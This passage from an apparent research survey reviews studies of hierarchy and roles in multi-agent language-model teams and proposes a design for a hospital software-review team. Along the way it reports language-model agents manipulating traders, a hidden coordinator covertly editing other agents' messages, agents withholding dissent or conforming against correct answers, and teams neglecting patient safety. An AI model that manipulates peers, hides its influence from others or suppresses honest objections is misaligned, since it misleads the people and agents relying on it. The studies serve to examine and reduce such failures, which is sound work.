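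If the facilitator had been biased, participants' complaints would probably not have revealed it. Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, even though the balance of who spoke hardly changed.

### A mediator with no opinions

The market simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) gives the best evidence that mediation can survive manipulation. Its 18 agents each produce one of three goods but benefit only from consuming the other two, so they have to trade. An agent that accepts a trade can cheat by taking its partner's goods and delivering nothing.

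The mediator is a piece of software that is free to use. At the start, the agents propose rules for it and vote on them. Two agents that have agreed on a trade can then both hand it over to the mediator, which applies the winning rule so that neither can cheat.

Ng and Shen compared eight versions of the market over 200 rounds while adding up to 16 agents programmed to cheat. Honest agents earned a total of 1,556 points with mediation and 1,209 with communication alone. Mediation also beat reputation scores, contracts, fines and the other mechanisms tested.

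The researchers then replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents that tried to manipulate the honest traders through messages and offers. The most damaging version lowered the honest traders' earnings by 13.3%, to 1,350. Their earnings stayed positive in every round, and the market recovered after each new wave of hostile agents.

Ng and Shen conclude that manipulative agents can weaken mediation but not break it. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only one run. One of the weaker attacks raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, which may mean that luck alone can move the total as much as the most damaging attack did. Ng and Shen also tested the manipulative agents only in markets with mediation, so it is hard to say how much worse a market without it would have done.

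The hostile agents never tried to win over the mediator, because it had no judgement to sway. They tried to manipulate the traders, who still had to decide whom to trust. The study supports using fixed rules where they are sufficient, but it doesn't show that a mediator open to argument would resist the same manipulation.

A fixed rule also enforces fairness in a narrower sense than people usually expect from a mediator. Voters could choose an option called "execute_fair", but it only carried out a trade on the terms first proposed. If a strong trader had pressed a weak one into a bad deal, the mediator would have enforced it. Mediation produced the highest earnings but divided them less equally than a version with an outside regulator did.

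### The experiment on rank that is still missing

None of these studies varies the rank of the disputants a mediator hears. Ko and colleagues changed the number of peers and their ability and style, but gave them no titles. Bai and colleagues changed the chair and its deputy but kept the other specialists' positions the same. Benchmarks for AI mediators such as ProMediate and SoCRATES mainly measure skill at mediation, and a skilful mediator could still favour the director.

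Earlier results support different predictions about whether a mediator will favour the higher-ranked agent. Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that titles mainly make their holders more stubborn, in which case a mediator that reads fixed arguments should hardly react to the titles. But in Bellina and colleagues' tests with supposed judges and policemen, titles also affected whoever read them. If that holds for mediators, they should lean towards the higher rank.

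Bai and colleagues' department could supply most of the experiment. Two surgeons with the same training, one titled "head of unit" and the other "staff surgeon", would disagree about whether to operate now. The researchers would record both arguments once, then ask a chair without a persona to rule on them twice, with the titles swapped the second time.

Detecting a tilt in the rulings would take far more than 20 cases. A 10-point tilt, from 50% to 60%, would require about 390 independent rulings under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. A 5-point tilt, similar to the larger persuasion gaps between ranked occupations, would require nearly 1,600 under each. Running the same few disputes hundreds of times would not be enough, because the result might depend on those particular disputes.

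## How much of the hierarchy is an artefact of the experiment?

If someone ran the title-swap test and found that the mediator leaned towards the head of unit, a sceptic could accept the figures and still deny that a hierarchy had emerged. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes the view, developed by Shanahan and colleagues, that a model in conversation is best understood as role-playing the character its prompt specifies. On this view, an agent told that it is a trainee defers because trainees in stories usually do. The sceptic could therefore say that the researcher introduced the deference by writing "trainee" in the prompt and then reported it as a discovery.

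The objection is stronger when the experiment is famous, because the training text then includes the published result. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised it against a study of the naming game, in which randomly paired agents earn points for choosing the same word and the whole population gradually settles on one. They showed the prompt to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a word that has just worked. An agent could produce the same transcript by responding to its partners or by recalling what it learned in training, so the transcript alone can't show that a convention emerged.

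In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original study, argue that recognising a game doesn't show that recognition drives the outcome. The models they questioned thought they faced a single partner and recommended sticking with the first successful word. If every pair had done this, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed. Small groups of agents committed to a new word could also overturn an established one, which is hard to explain if agents were only repeating a known outcome.

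This is a good answer for the naming game, where models can't learn from their training text which word will win. It is weaker for role prompts, because any reader knows that a leader is supposed to win against a junior. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game because it has no known winner. When they informally tested the ultimatum game, whose usual result is well known, most models gave the published research as the basis for their choices.

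The objection does not apply to some findings about groups. Chen's agents copied whatever their group had done before, even when the group had favoured outsiders, so they were not simply reproducing the textbook result that people favour their own group.

### Telling the model which experiment it is in

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how recognising an experiment affects a model's behaviour by naming the experiment in only some prompts. One test was a text version of Asch's line-matching task, in which five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model replied. When the prompt described an ordinary group task, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials. When the prompt called the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials. With invented symbols in place of the lines,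 naming the experiment raised conformity from zero to 39.2%. Without a persona, two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt named it and also described the agent as someone who values group harmony, the larger Llama model conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines.

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it often stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, so it evidently hadn't misjudged the lines. But the name "conformity experiment" could itself prompt the model to conform, so it may have done so without recalling Asch's results. Bose has not yet tried calling the same task a study of something else, which would help to separate these explanations.

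Another of Bose's tests shows how a persona can hide the effect an experiment is meant to measure. A scripted peer either did the agent a favour or didn't, and then made a burdensome request. Whether or not it had received the favour, an agent described as warm and cooperative always agreed, and one described as sceptical and independent almost never did. Barkett's senior agent was told in its prompt that its assessments carried the most weight, and this description may have been similarly overpowering.

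### The PIMMUR principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, sets out six requirements for simulations of social behaviour and checks 576 studies from 350 papers against them.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, character or values | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 93% |
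| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 84% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not dictate the result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is testing | 38% |
| Realism | Claims of human likeness rest on human data | 36% |

Only 14 studies met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. The principles that matter most for role prompts are minimal control and unawareness. A prompt that dictates the result breaks minimal control, even if the experiment is too obscure for the model to recognise. A neutral prompt can still break unawareness if it describes a famous experiment.

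A role prompt can easily include instructions to control the group. A leader prompt in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) tells the leader to "Give instructions to members, evaluate deliverables, and make final decisions." That is reasonable in a study of whether the leader's visibility matters. But if the leader then gives most of the instructions, it is following the prompt, and this is not evidence that the title "leader" made it bossy.

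PIMMUR tested unawareness by giving each study's instructions to six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asking what the experiment was about. The models identified it in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 84% for studies of conformity but 33% for the eight studies of identity, self-disclosure and status. These figures measure what models can work out when asked, so they don't show that agents in the original simulations used this knowledge.

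The same six models judged whether each prompt steered agents towards the result, and on average they found steering in 50.6% of cases. This figure is a rough estimate because the models disagreed widely with each other and did not always agree with human reviewers. GPT-5.6 Terra found steering in 72% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27%. Human reviewers checked a sample of 33 simulations, and their agreement with the models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. The models also tended to object to personality descriptions that the human reviewers considered legitimate.

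### One effect that shrank and one that survived

The researchers also reran five published simulations. The clearest case is a study of fake news, because they changed only one instruction. Thirty agents with different backgrounds talked to one another for 20 rounds after two of them received a false story. The original prompt instructed every agent to show confirmation bias, that is, to favour information that fits its existing beliefs. At the end, 56.1% of agents believed the story with that instruction, compared with 32.8% without it.

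The agents' written reasoning changed too. When given the instruction, they repeated it almost word for word as their reason for believing the story. Without it, they more often asked for independent confirmation or used what they knew about the subject.

More than half of the final belief remained, so the instruction accounted for only part of the effect. The evidence is limited, because each version had only 18 runs, three for each of six stories, and all of them used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Still, the comparison shows how much a single sentence can contribute. Yang and colleagues' follower prompt includes the same kind of sentence, "Wait for and follow the leader's directives".

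A rerun of a simulation about popularity had a different result. In the original, agents joined a network one at a time, saw how many friends everyone had and chose whom to befriend. A few ended up with far more friends than the rest. In the rerun, the researchers hid the friend counts and had each newcomer talk to everyone before choosing. Popularity remained about as unequal, so the inequality did not depend on showing agents the numbers. But the rerun also gave agents different personalities, and the inequality may have persisted because friendlier agents attracted more friends.

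The PIMMUR paper suggests using a model trained only on historical text, so that it doesn't recognise the experiment. Text written before 1950 would not include Asch's experiments or the Stanford prison experiment, but it would still include plenty of novels about servants and masters. Comparing this model with a modern one could therefore separate the two parts of the sceptic's objection, remembered research and familiar stories.

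### One persona in three formats

A robustness audit changes details that should not matter and checks whether the result still holds. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one model. In this game, defecting earns more in any one round, but two cooperators earn more than two defectors.

Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a small table, and tested each format in 30 runs. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated in 98.2% of choices when the persona was a paragraph and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list.

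| Model | Change in cooperation, paragraph to list | Change in cooperation, paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 points | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 |

The list and the table shortened some phrases, but in much the same way, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated 97% of the time with the table. No simple rule, such as "structured text makes models more competitive", fits all four models.

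The size of the effect also depended on the partner. Ye and colleagues had each model play against four simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move. Switching GPT-5.2 from a paragraph to a list changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Perhaps the effect was larger between copies because each defection provoked another. Switching from a paragraph to a table changed cooperation by 59 points against the programs but only 1 point between copies. A change of format that has little effect in one group can therefore have a large effect in another.

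In a second simulation, where 100 agents posted and replied on a social network, Ye and colleagues rewrote the agents' personas from bullet points to prose. GPT-5.2 agents almost always took the same type of action as before, but the share of their interactions with agents who held different views rose by 5 percentage points. Persona format could therefore affect the results of studies that measure influence by counting who mentions whom, as Faulkner and colleagues' did.

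### What a single wording of "leader" can show

Many of the experiments on hierarchy use one prompt for the leader and one for the follower. Running them more often reduces chance variation between runs, but it doesn't show what another reasonable wording would have done. If effects vary between wordings and also between runs, then roughly:

error variance = (variance between wordings) / (number of wordings) + (variance between runs) / (total number of runs)

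Suppose the effect of a leader title has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between wordings and 30 between runs of the same wording. With 100 runs of one wording, a researcher would report a standard error of 3 points. The standard error would be about 15 points if the result were used to estimate the effect of leader titles in general. Testing ten wordings with ten runs each would also take 100 runs, but would reduce that error to less than 6 points.

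Barkett's gap of 35 points is therefore good evidence about that pair of prompts and much weaker evidence about senior and junior titles. Choi and colleagues' nine titles provide broader evidence, although all nine appeared in the same surrounding prompt. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) tests three pairs of roles on identical GPT agents: explainer and verifier, comprehensive and selective analyst, and proponent and opponent. The first role in each pair generally gained more influence over the group's communication, so a quirk of one word is an unlikely explanation. But a comprehensive analyst probably says more than a selective one, so the advantage may come from what the roles tell agents to do.

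Controls have already ruled out some artefacts. In Borah's experiment, the agent that moved last behaved the same without the title of king, and Del Giudice and colleagues found that factions followed false names and even colours. The prison study has no such control, since every version kept the guard and prisoner roles and the prison setting.

Parts of the experiment other than the prompt can also produce artefacts. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared coding teams with and without an agent that had been told it was the coordinator. The two kinds of team appeared to differ, but the difference disappeared when the researchers reran the experiment with the grading tests out of the agents' reach. They concluded that the original difference was an artefact. Naming a coordinator also did not make that agent the centre of the team's communication.

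### Why an effect of wording can still be real

The prompt is part of any deployed system. If a hospital's trainee agent never questions its senior agent, errors will get through whether the trainee is actually deferring or acting out a story about trainees. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts this and exempts studies that ask only how a given group of machines behaves. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise treat roles as design decisions, to be judged by whether the system does what its designers wanted.

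The reply is right, but it supports only a narrow claim, because the deference could disappear or get worse if the hospital rewrote the trainee's paragraph as a list. The reply also doesn't cover effects that depend on an agent recognising an experiment, since a working agent's prompt won't normally include any sign of one. A broader claim would therefore need more evidence.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
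|---|---|---|
| Human society | Job titles silence junior staff | Human data on the same behaviour, and agents that neither recognise the experiment nor receive the result in their prompts |
| Language models in general | Models defer to higher titles | Many wordings, unfamiliar tasks and several model families |
| One deployed configuration | This trainee agent defers to this senior agent | The exact prompts, models and software, tested on realistic tasks and retested after every change |

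Claims about human society are the hardest to support. A review cited in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) found that 22 of 35 social simulations relied mainly on whether the behaviour looked believable. But a model trained on thousands of office novels will write a believable junior employee even if real juniors keep quiet for different reasons. Even a match with human data may only mean that the original study was in the model's training data. People can know the research too, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. But researchers can recruit people who have never heard of the experiment, and it is much harder to find a model that wasn't trained on it.

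An earlier position paper by Ye's team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), considers the objection that full audits cost too much. It proposes matching the audit to the claim, with only a few checks for an exploratory study and the most for policy advice. For a study of role prompts, an obvious first check is to vary the wording of the role. Testing five wordings on four models, with 30 runs per combination, takes 600 runs, which is affordable for short conversations but expensive for agents that work for hours.

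### Checks for a study of role prompts

1. Reword the roles in several ways, including as a paragraph and as a list, and report the result for each version.
2. Replace the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent A" and "Agent B", and remove phrases that hint at rank.
3. Swap the titles between the agents, leaving their arguments, powers and speaking order unchanged.
4. Repeat the experiment on several model families, including any model the conclusion is supposed to cover.
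5. Start every run afresh, and treat the run as the unit of analysis, because messages within one conversation influence each other.
6. If a model judges the results, have people label a random sample without seeing its verdicts, and report how often they agree.

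## How should roles be assigned in an organisation of agents?

Developers who name one agent "manager" often also let it reject the other agents' work. Borah's games suggest that giving an agent a power can matter far more than giving it a title, so developers should decide on the two separately. The evidence so far supports making one agent responsible for the whole result, but it gives little reason to let a manager demand revisions based only on its own opinion.

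### A manager that can send work back

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops. Two teams covered each laptop, and both worked in the same order:

1. A researcher collects the specifications and customer reviews.
2. An analyst looks for patterns in them.
3. A writer drafts the report.
4. A critic checks the draft against the sources.

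A manager read the work between steps. It could only comment in the flat team, but in the hierarchical team it could order any worker to redo its part, up to twice per report. The researchers filled the roles at random from a pool of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave both teams the same line-up for each laptop. The same five models then scored every report from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
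|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat team scored higher than the hierarchical team on utility (d = 0.42, p = .009) and clarity (d = 0.34, p = .030), but only by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Here d is the average difference between the two teams' reports on the same laptop, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens and 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", though this was fewer than two extra hedging words per report.

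People might not notice any of this. Two human raters compared the teams' reports about 20 laptops without knowing which team had written which. Leaving out ties, they chose the flat team's report 21 times out of 39, and one rater mostly preferred the hierarchical team's.

The gap arose during revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft contained about as many hedges as the flat team's report. When the manager sent work back, the writer typically kept 88% of its text, softened some claims and added a few qualifications. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its power, the hierarchical report scored slightly higher than the flat one, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the writer was complying with the manager rather than rethinking its analysis. But the team had only about ten customer reviews per laptop, so some of the added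 caution may have been justified.

The experiment also changed more than the manager's authority. The flat team never revised anything, because its run ended as soon as the critic finished. The hierarchical manager could also read all the earlier work, while the flat team's manager saw only the latest piece. A better test of authority would have a peer suggest the same revision that the manager orders. If the writer hedged just as much after the peer's suggestion, the hedging would come from the revision rather than the manager's authority.

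Agachan and colleagues say that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, but they didn't test this directly. The specifications were the only part of each report with an answer key, and they were all correct in 85 of the 86 reports, so the manager had almost no errors to fix.

### When nobody owns the whole result

The main argument for assigning a role comes from teams in which every agent did its own part and none checked the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

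The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program, by 59 percentage points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five Claude models, at 3 points. A model can therefore have a small gap on one task and a large gap on another.

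The researchers tried several remedies. One was a safety lead, a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to edit any file. Another was a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score compared with the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The score is either the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

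| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Only the combination of the lead and the document worked fairly reliably. The lead alone made a large difference on the sepsis task but almost none on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task, even when they were prompted to look for safety problems.

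Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less about a shared problem because someone else could deal with it. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and those that noticed it was missing patients tried to fix it less often. Differences in testing and fixing statistically account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on sepsis, but only 6% of the document's benefit. The document seems instead to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

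This explanation is plausible for sepsis but much weaker for news, where the same behaviours explained little. The researchers assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours, so an unmeasured difference between runs could have affected both testing and safety. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

Two of the less successful remedies show why a single owner may matter. One made every coder responsible for the whole system's safety and free to fix any problem. The other had coders report concerns to the manager, who decided what to do. Neither closed the gap on sepsis. The teams already had a manager, so a hierarchy alone evidently doesn't ensure that anyone checks the result.

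The study gave the lead its title, duty and editing power together, and did not test an "Agent E" with the same duty and power but no title. It therefore supports giving one agent the job, but provides little evidence about what to call that agent. A higher safety score also does not mean a better program overall, since a program that treated every patient would score 100% and exceed the budget.

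Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, describes a similar problem in teams without a hierarchy. Its agents made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. The company then assigned planning and execution to separate agents. This is the company's account of its own product, without a controlled comparison, but it matches what happened in the sepsis teams.

### What a flat team saves and loses

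Removing the manager from a team of agents only slightly reduces the number of reasoning turns if the agents still have to talk to each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a single agent needed about 7 turns per task, teams with a central coordinator needed 27.7, and teams whose members dealt directly with each other needed 26.1. Teams whose agents worked independently, without talking to each other, needed only 58% more turns than the single agent.

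A flat layout can protect a team against corrupted messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced faults into the messages of three kinds of team. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.2% for hierarchical teams and 3.3% for teams that worked in a chain. The advantage came from an extra direct path for the evidence, so an agent further along could still receive it when one message went wrong. A developer could also add such a path to a team with a manager.

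Flat and hierarchical teams failed silently, meaning that no error appeared, at about the same rate. In the runs where the researchers could check for silent failures, flat teams failed 32.1% of the time and hierarchical teams 94.7%. However, 51.6% of the flat teams' failures were silent, compared with 18.1% of the hierarchical teams' failures. Multiplying these figures gives a silent failure in about 17% of those runs for both layouts.

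An older experiment produced the opposite ranking. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points of accuracy when some agents made mistakes, flat teams lost 10.5 and chains lost 23.7. That study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and its layouts may have differed from the newer study's in structure as well as name. Together, the two results don't show that either flat or hierarchical teams are better in general. But chains were fragile in both, so whoever makes the decision should have more than one way to get the evidence.

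### Telling workers who coordinates them

In many products, a coordinating agent directs workers that don't know it exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* compares this arrangement with a visible leader and with a flat team. Each group had five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. The hidden coordinator edited the group's messages at set times, and the result appeared to the workers as a notice that "Team policy has been updated".

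In the first task, an automated building system made increasingly abusive demands on the agents, ending with an order to expel one of them into the cold. Agents could speak to the group, message one other agent or write a private monologue. The study's "dissociation" index adds the share of private monologue to a count of protective words and subtracts a count of sexual words. Groups with a hidden coordinator scored almost one standard deviation higher on this index than groups with a visible leader.

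The index comes entirely from text that the models generated, and nobody systematically checked the word counts against human judgement, so it should not be read as a measure of distress or any other inner state. The most striking result is that the hidden coordinator used private monologue for 44% of its actions, compared with 22% for the visible leader. A simple explanation is that its prompt had told it that the others could not directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly.

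Workers with a hidden coordinator used private monologue for 11% of their actions, compared with 6% for members of flat teams, even though both had the same role prompt. The edited messages or the unusually quiet fifth member may have caused the difference.

In the second task, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, including a security hole. Groups in every arrangement found nearly all of them, so the task was too easy to show whether secrecy affects the quality of work. The scoring was also loose, because it counted keywords, and every review of a specification without planted errors contained some of them.

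The case for openness therefore rests partly on other evidence. In Slumbers and colleagues' Mars settlement, announcing the leader to everyone worked better than telling only some agents, though barely better than having no leader. Disclosure also takes little effort and lets workers tell a coordinator's edit from a genuine rule.

### A five-agent review team

Suppose a hospital wants five agents to review each change to its prescription software before release. Tests can reveal some problems, such as a wrong dose limit, but others, such as an unclear warning, require judgement.

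| Agent | What all five agents read about it | What the software lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Each reviews the whole change | Record objections that no other agent can edit or delete |
| D | Writes the safety requirements and passes on questions | Send messages, but not reject work |
| E | Is responsible for the safety of the complete system | Run the whole system and block a release when a test fails |

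The agents have jobs but no ranks or personalities. In experiments by Barkett and by Choi and colleagues, a title seemed to make an agent less willing to change its mind. Bai and colleagues found that chair personas shifted decisions that should have depended on the case. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) reports that calling agents "teacher" and "student" made group discussions of logic puzzles more rigid, and that the group sometimes led teachers to abandon correct initial answers. Support for leaving out ranks is moderate, because several experiments agree but many of the models they used are small or old.

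Every agent sees the same list of jobs, so A, B and C know where to send a problem that affects the whole system. Support for sharing the list is weak, as the evidence on hidden coordinators shows. Leaving out which company's model each agent runs on has better support, since naming the companies split the groups that Del Giudice and colleagues studied into factions.

Of the roles here, E's responsibility for the complete system has the strongest evidence, though that evidence comes from one study of Claude models. D's safety requirements belong with this role, because the safety lead and the requirements document worked best together. The only difference between E and the original safety lead is that E can't edit the software, because it would then have to approve its own changes. This may reduce the benefit, since the original lead could fix problems as soon as it found them.

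D cannot order a reviewer to redo its work. Agents revise only when a test fails or a required section is missing, as Agachan and colleagues recommend. Their results give a reason to avoid revisions based on a manager's opinion, but they did not test the rule they recommend. E can likewise block a release only when a test fails, so it can't impose its taste on the others.

### Collecting first judgments

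A, B and C each read the whole change and write down the problems they find before seeing anyone else's list. They also note any evidence against their own view. The software then shows all three lists to everyone at once, and the reviewers discuss them.

Collecting each agent's answer privately before a discussion keeps a good observation from being lost before anyone hears it. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, agents answered privately before joining a group of three. Showing everyone those answers at the start of the discussion improved results modestly. Every version of the experiment included private answers, so the experiments don't measure how much those answers helped by themselves.

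Early answers also have a drawback, because agents may anchor on them. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a jury simulation, found that agents rarely changed their first votes. The reviewers therefore list problems first and give no verdict until they have read one another's lists. This is a reasonable guess at how to limit anchoring, but it has not been tested.

The software chooses the speaking order at random. In one version of Tak and colleagues' set-up, agents could bid for the next turn, and those with wrong answers bid substantially higher than those with right ones. A queue based on urgency would therefore have given the mistaken agents more chances to speak.

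During the discussion, the prompts ask for honest disagreement and avoid phrases about team harmony. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, explain why with a simple model of a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. An agent that disagrees with the visible majority hides its view with probability c. When it does, it adopts the majority's answer privately as well with probability a. Seeing dissent also makes agents reconsider, which moves them towards the right answer at a net rate γ. A small correct minority can grow only if:

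c < γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. A group can then recover if its agents hide just under half of their disagreements, but not if they hide two thirds. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 0.40, because agents then usually abandon the views they hide.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. Asking agents to answer honestly made them hide disagreement less, and asking them to value cohesion made them hide it more. On three of four sets of tasks, groups further above their limit gained less from discussion. The researchers also set the rate directly in four models. Making agents always follow the majority nearly removed the benefit of discussion. Making them always state their own view helped only one model, because the other three already did so. An instruction to be honest is therefore worth including, but it won't help every team.

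Models that reason before answering hid their answers less often but tended to share only the evidence that supported those answers. A, B and C must therefore also list the evidence against their own view, though Mansuri and colleagues didn't test that instruction.

### Getting one objection to the final decision

The reviewers' original lists go to the final decision unedited, alongside any summary of the discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that facts can get lost in discussion, which can change the group's judgment. In about 65 to 76% of cases, the group's majority view also matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, even though the agents had started with different evidence. A summary might therefore repeat what the model would have said anyway and leave out a fact that should have changed its answer.

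Groups of agents often fail to adopt a correct minority's answer. When one of Tak and colleagues' three agents started with the right answer, the group's final score was lower than that agent's initial score in about half of the runs. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports a narrower failure, in which a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view, in 4.7% of about 15,600 checks. The two rates aren't comparable, because the 15,600 checks include cases with no correct minority.

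A majority vote among A, B and C would make this worse. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a real flaw and they make their mistakes independently:

chance that at least one notices = 1 − 0.4³ = 94%

chance that at least two notice = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65%

But letting any reviewer block a release would cause too many false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 20% of sound changes, independently of one another, 49% of sound changes will draw at least one objection, while only 10% will draw objections from a majority.

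So one objection is enough to start a check, but not to stop the release. The final decision then follows fixed rules:

1. If a test can settle the objection, E runs it. A failed test blocks the release, and a passed test closes the objection.
2. If no test can settle it, a person at the hospital reads the original objection and decides.
3. If nobody objects and all the required tests pass, the software approves the change.

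Ng and Shen's market supports using fixed rules where they are sufficient, but no experiment has tested the whole procedure. The 94% figure is too high if the reviewers share a model, because they will tend to miss the same flaws. Using different models should help, as long as the software, not the agents, keeps track of which model each reviewer uses.

The hospital should test the team on past changes with known flaws and compare it with one agent doing the entire review. It should also run the team without E to see whether that role is worth keeping. Srinivasan and colleagues found gaps between teams and single agents of 1 to 59 points on the same task, depending on the Claude model, so the hospital shouldn't rely on results from another hospital's team. If the single agent catches as many flaws with no more false alarms, the hospital doesn't need the other four.
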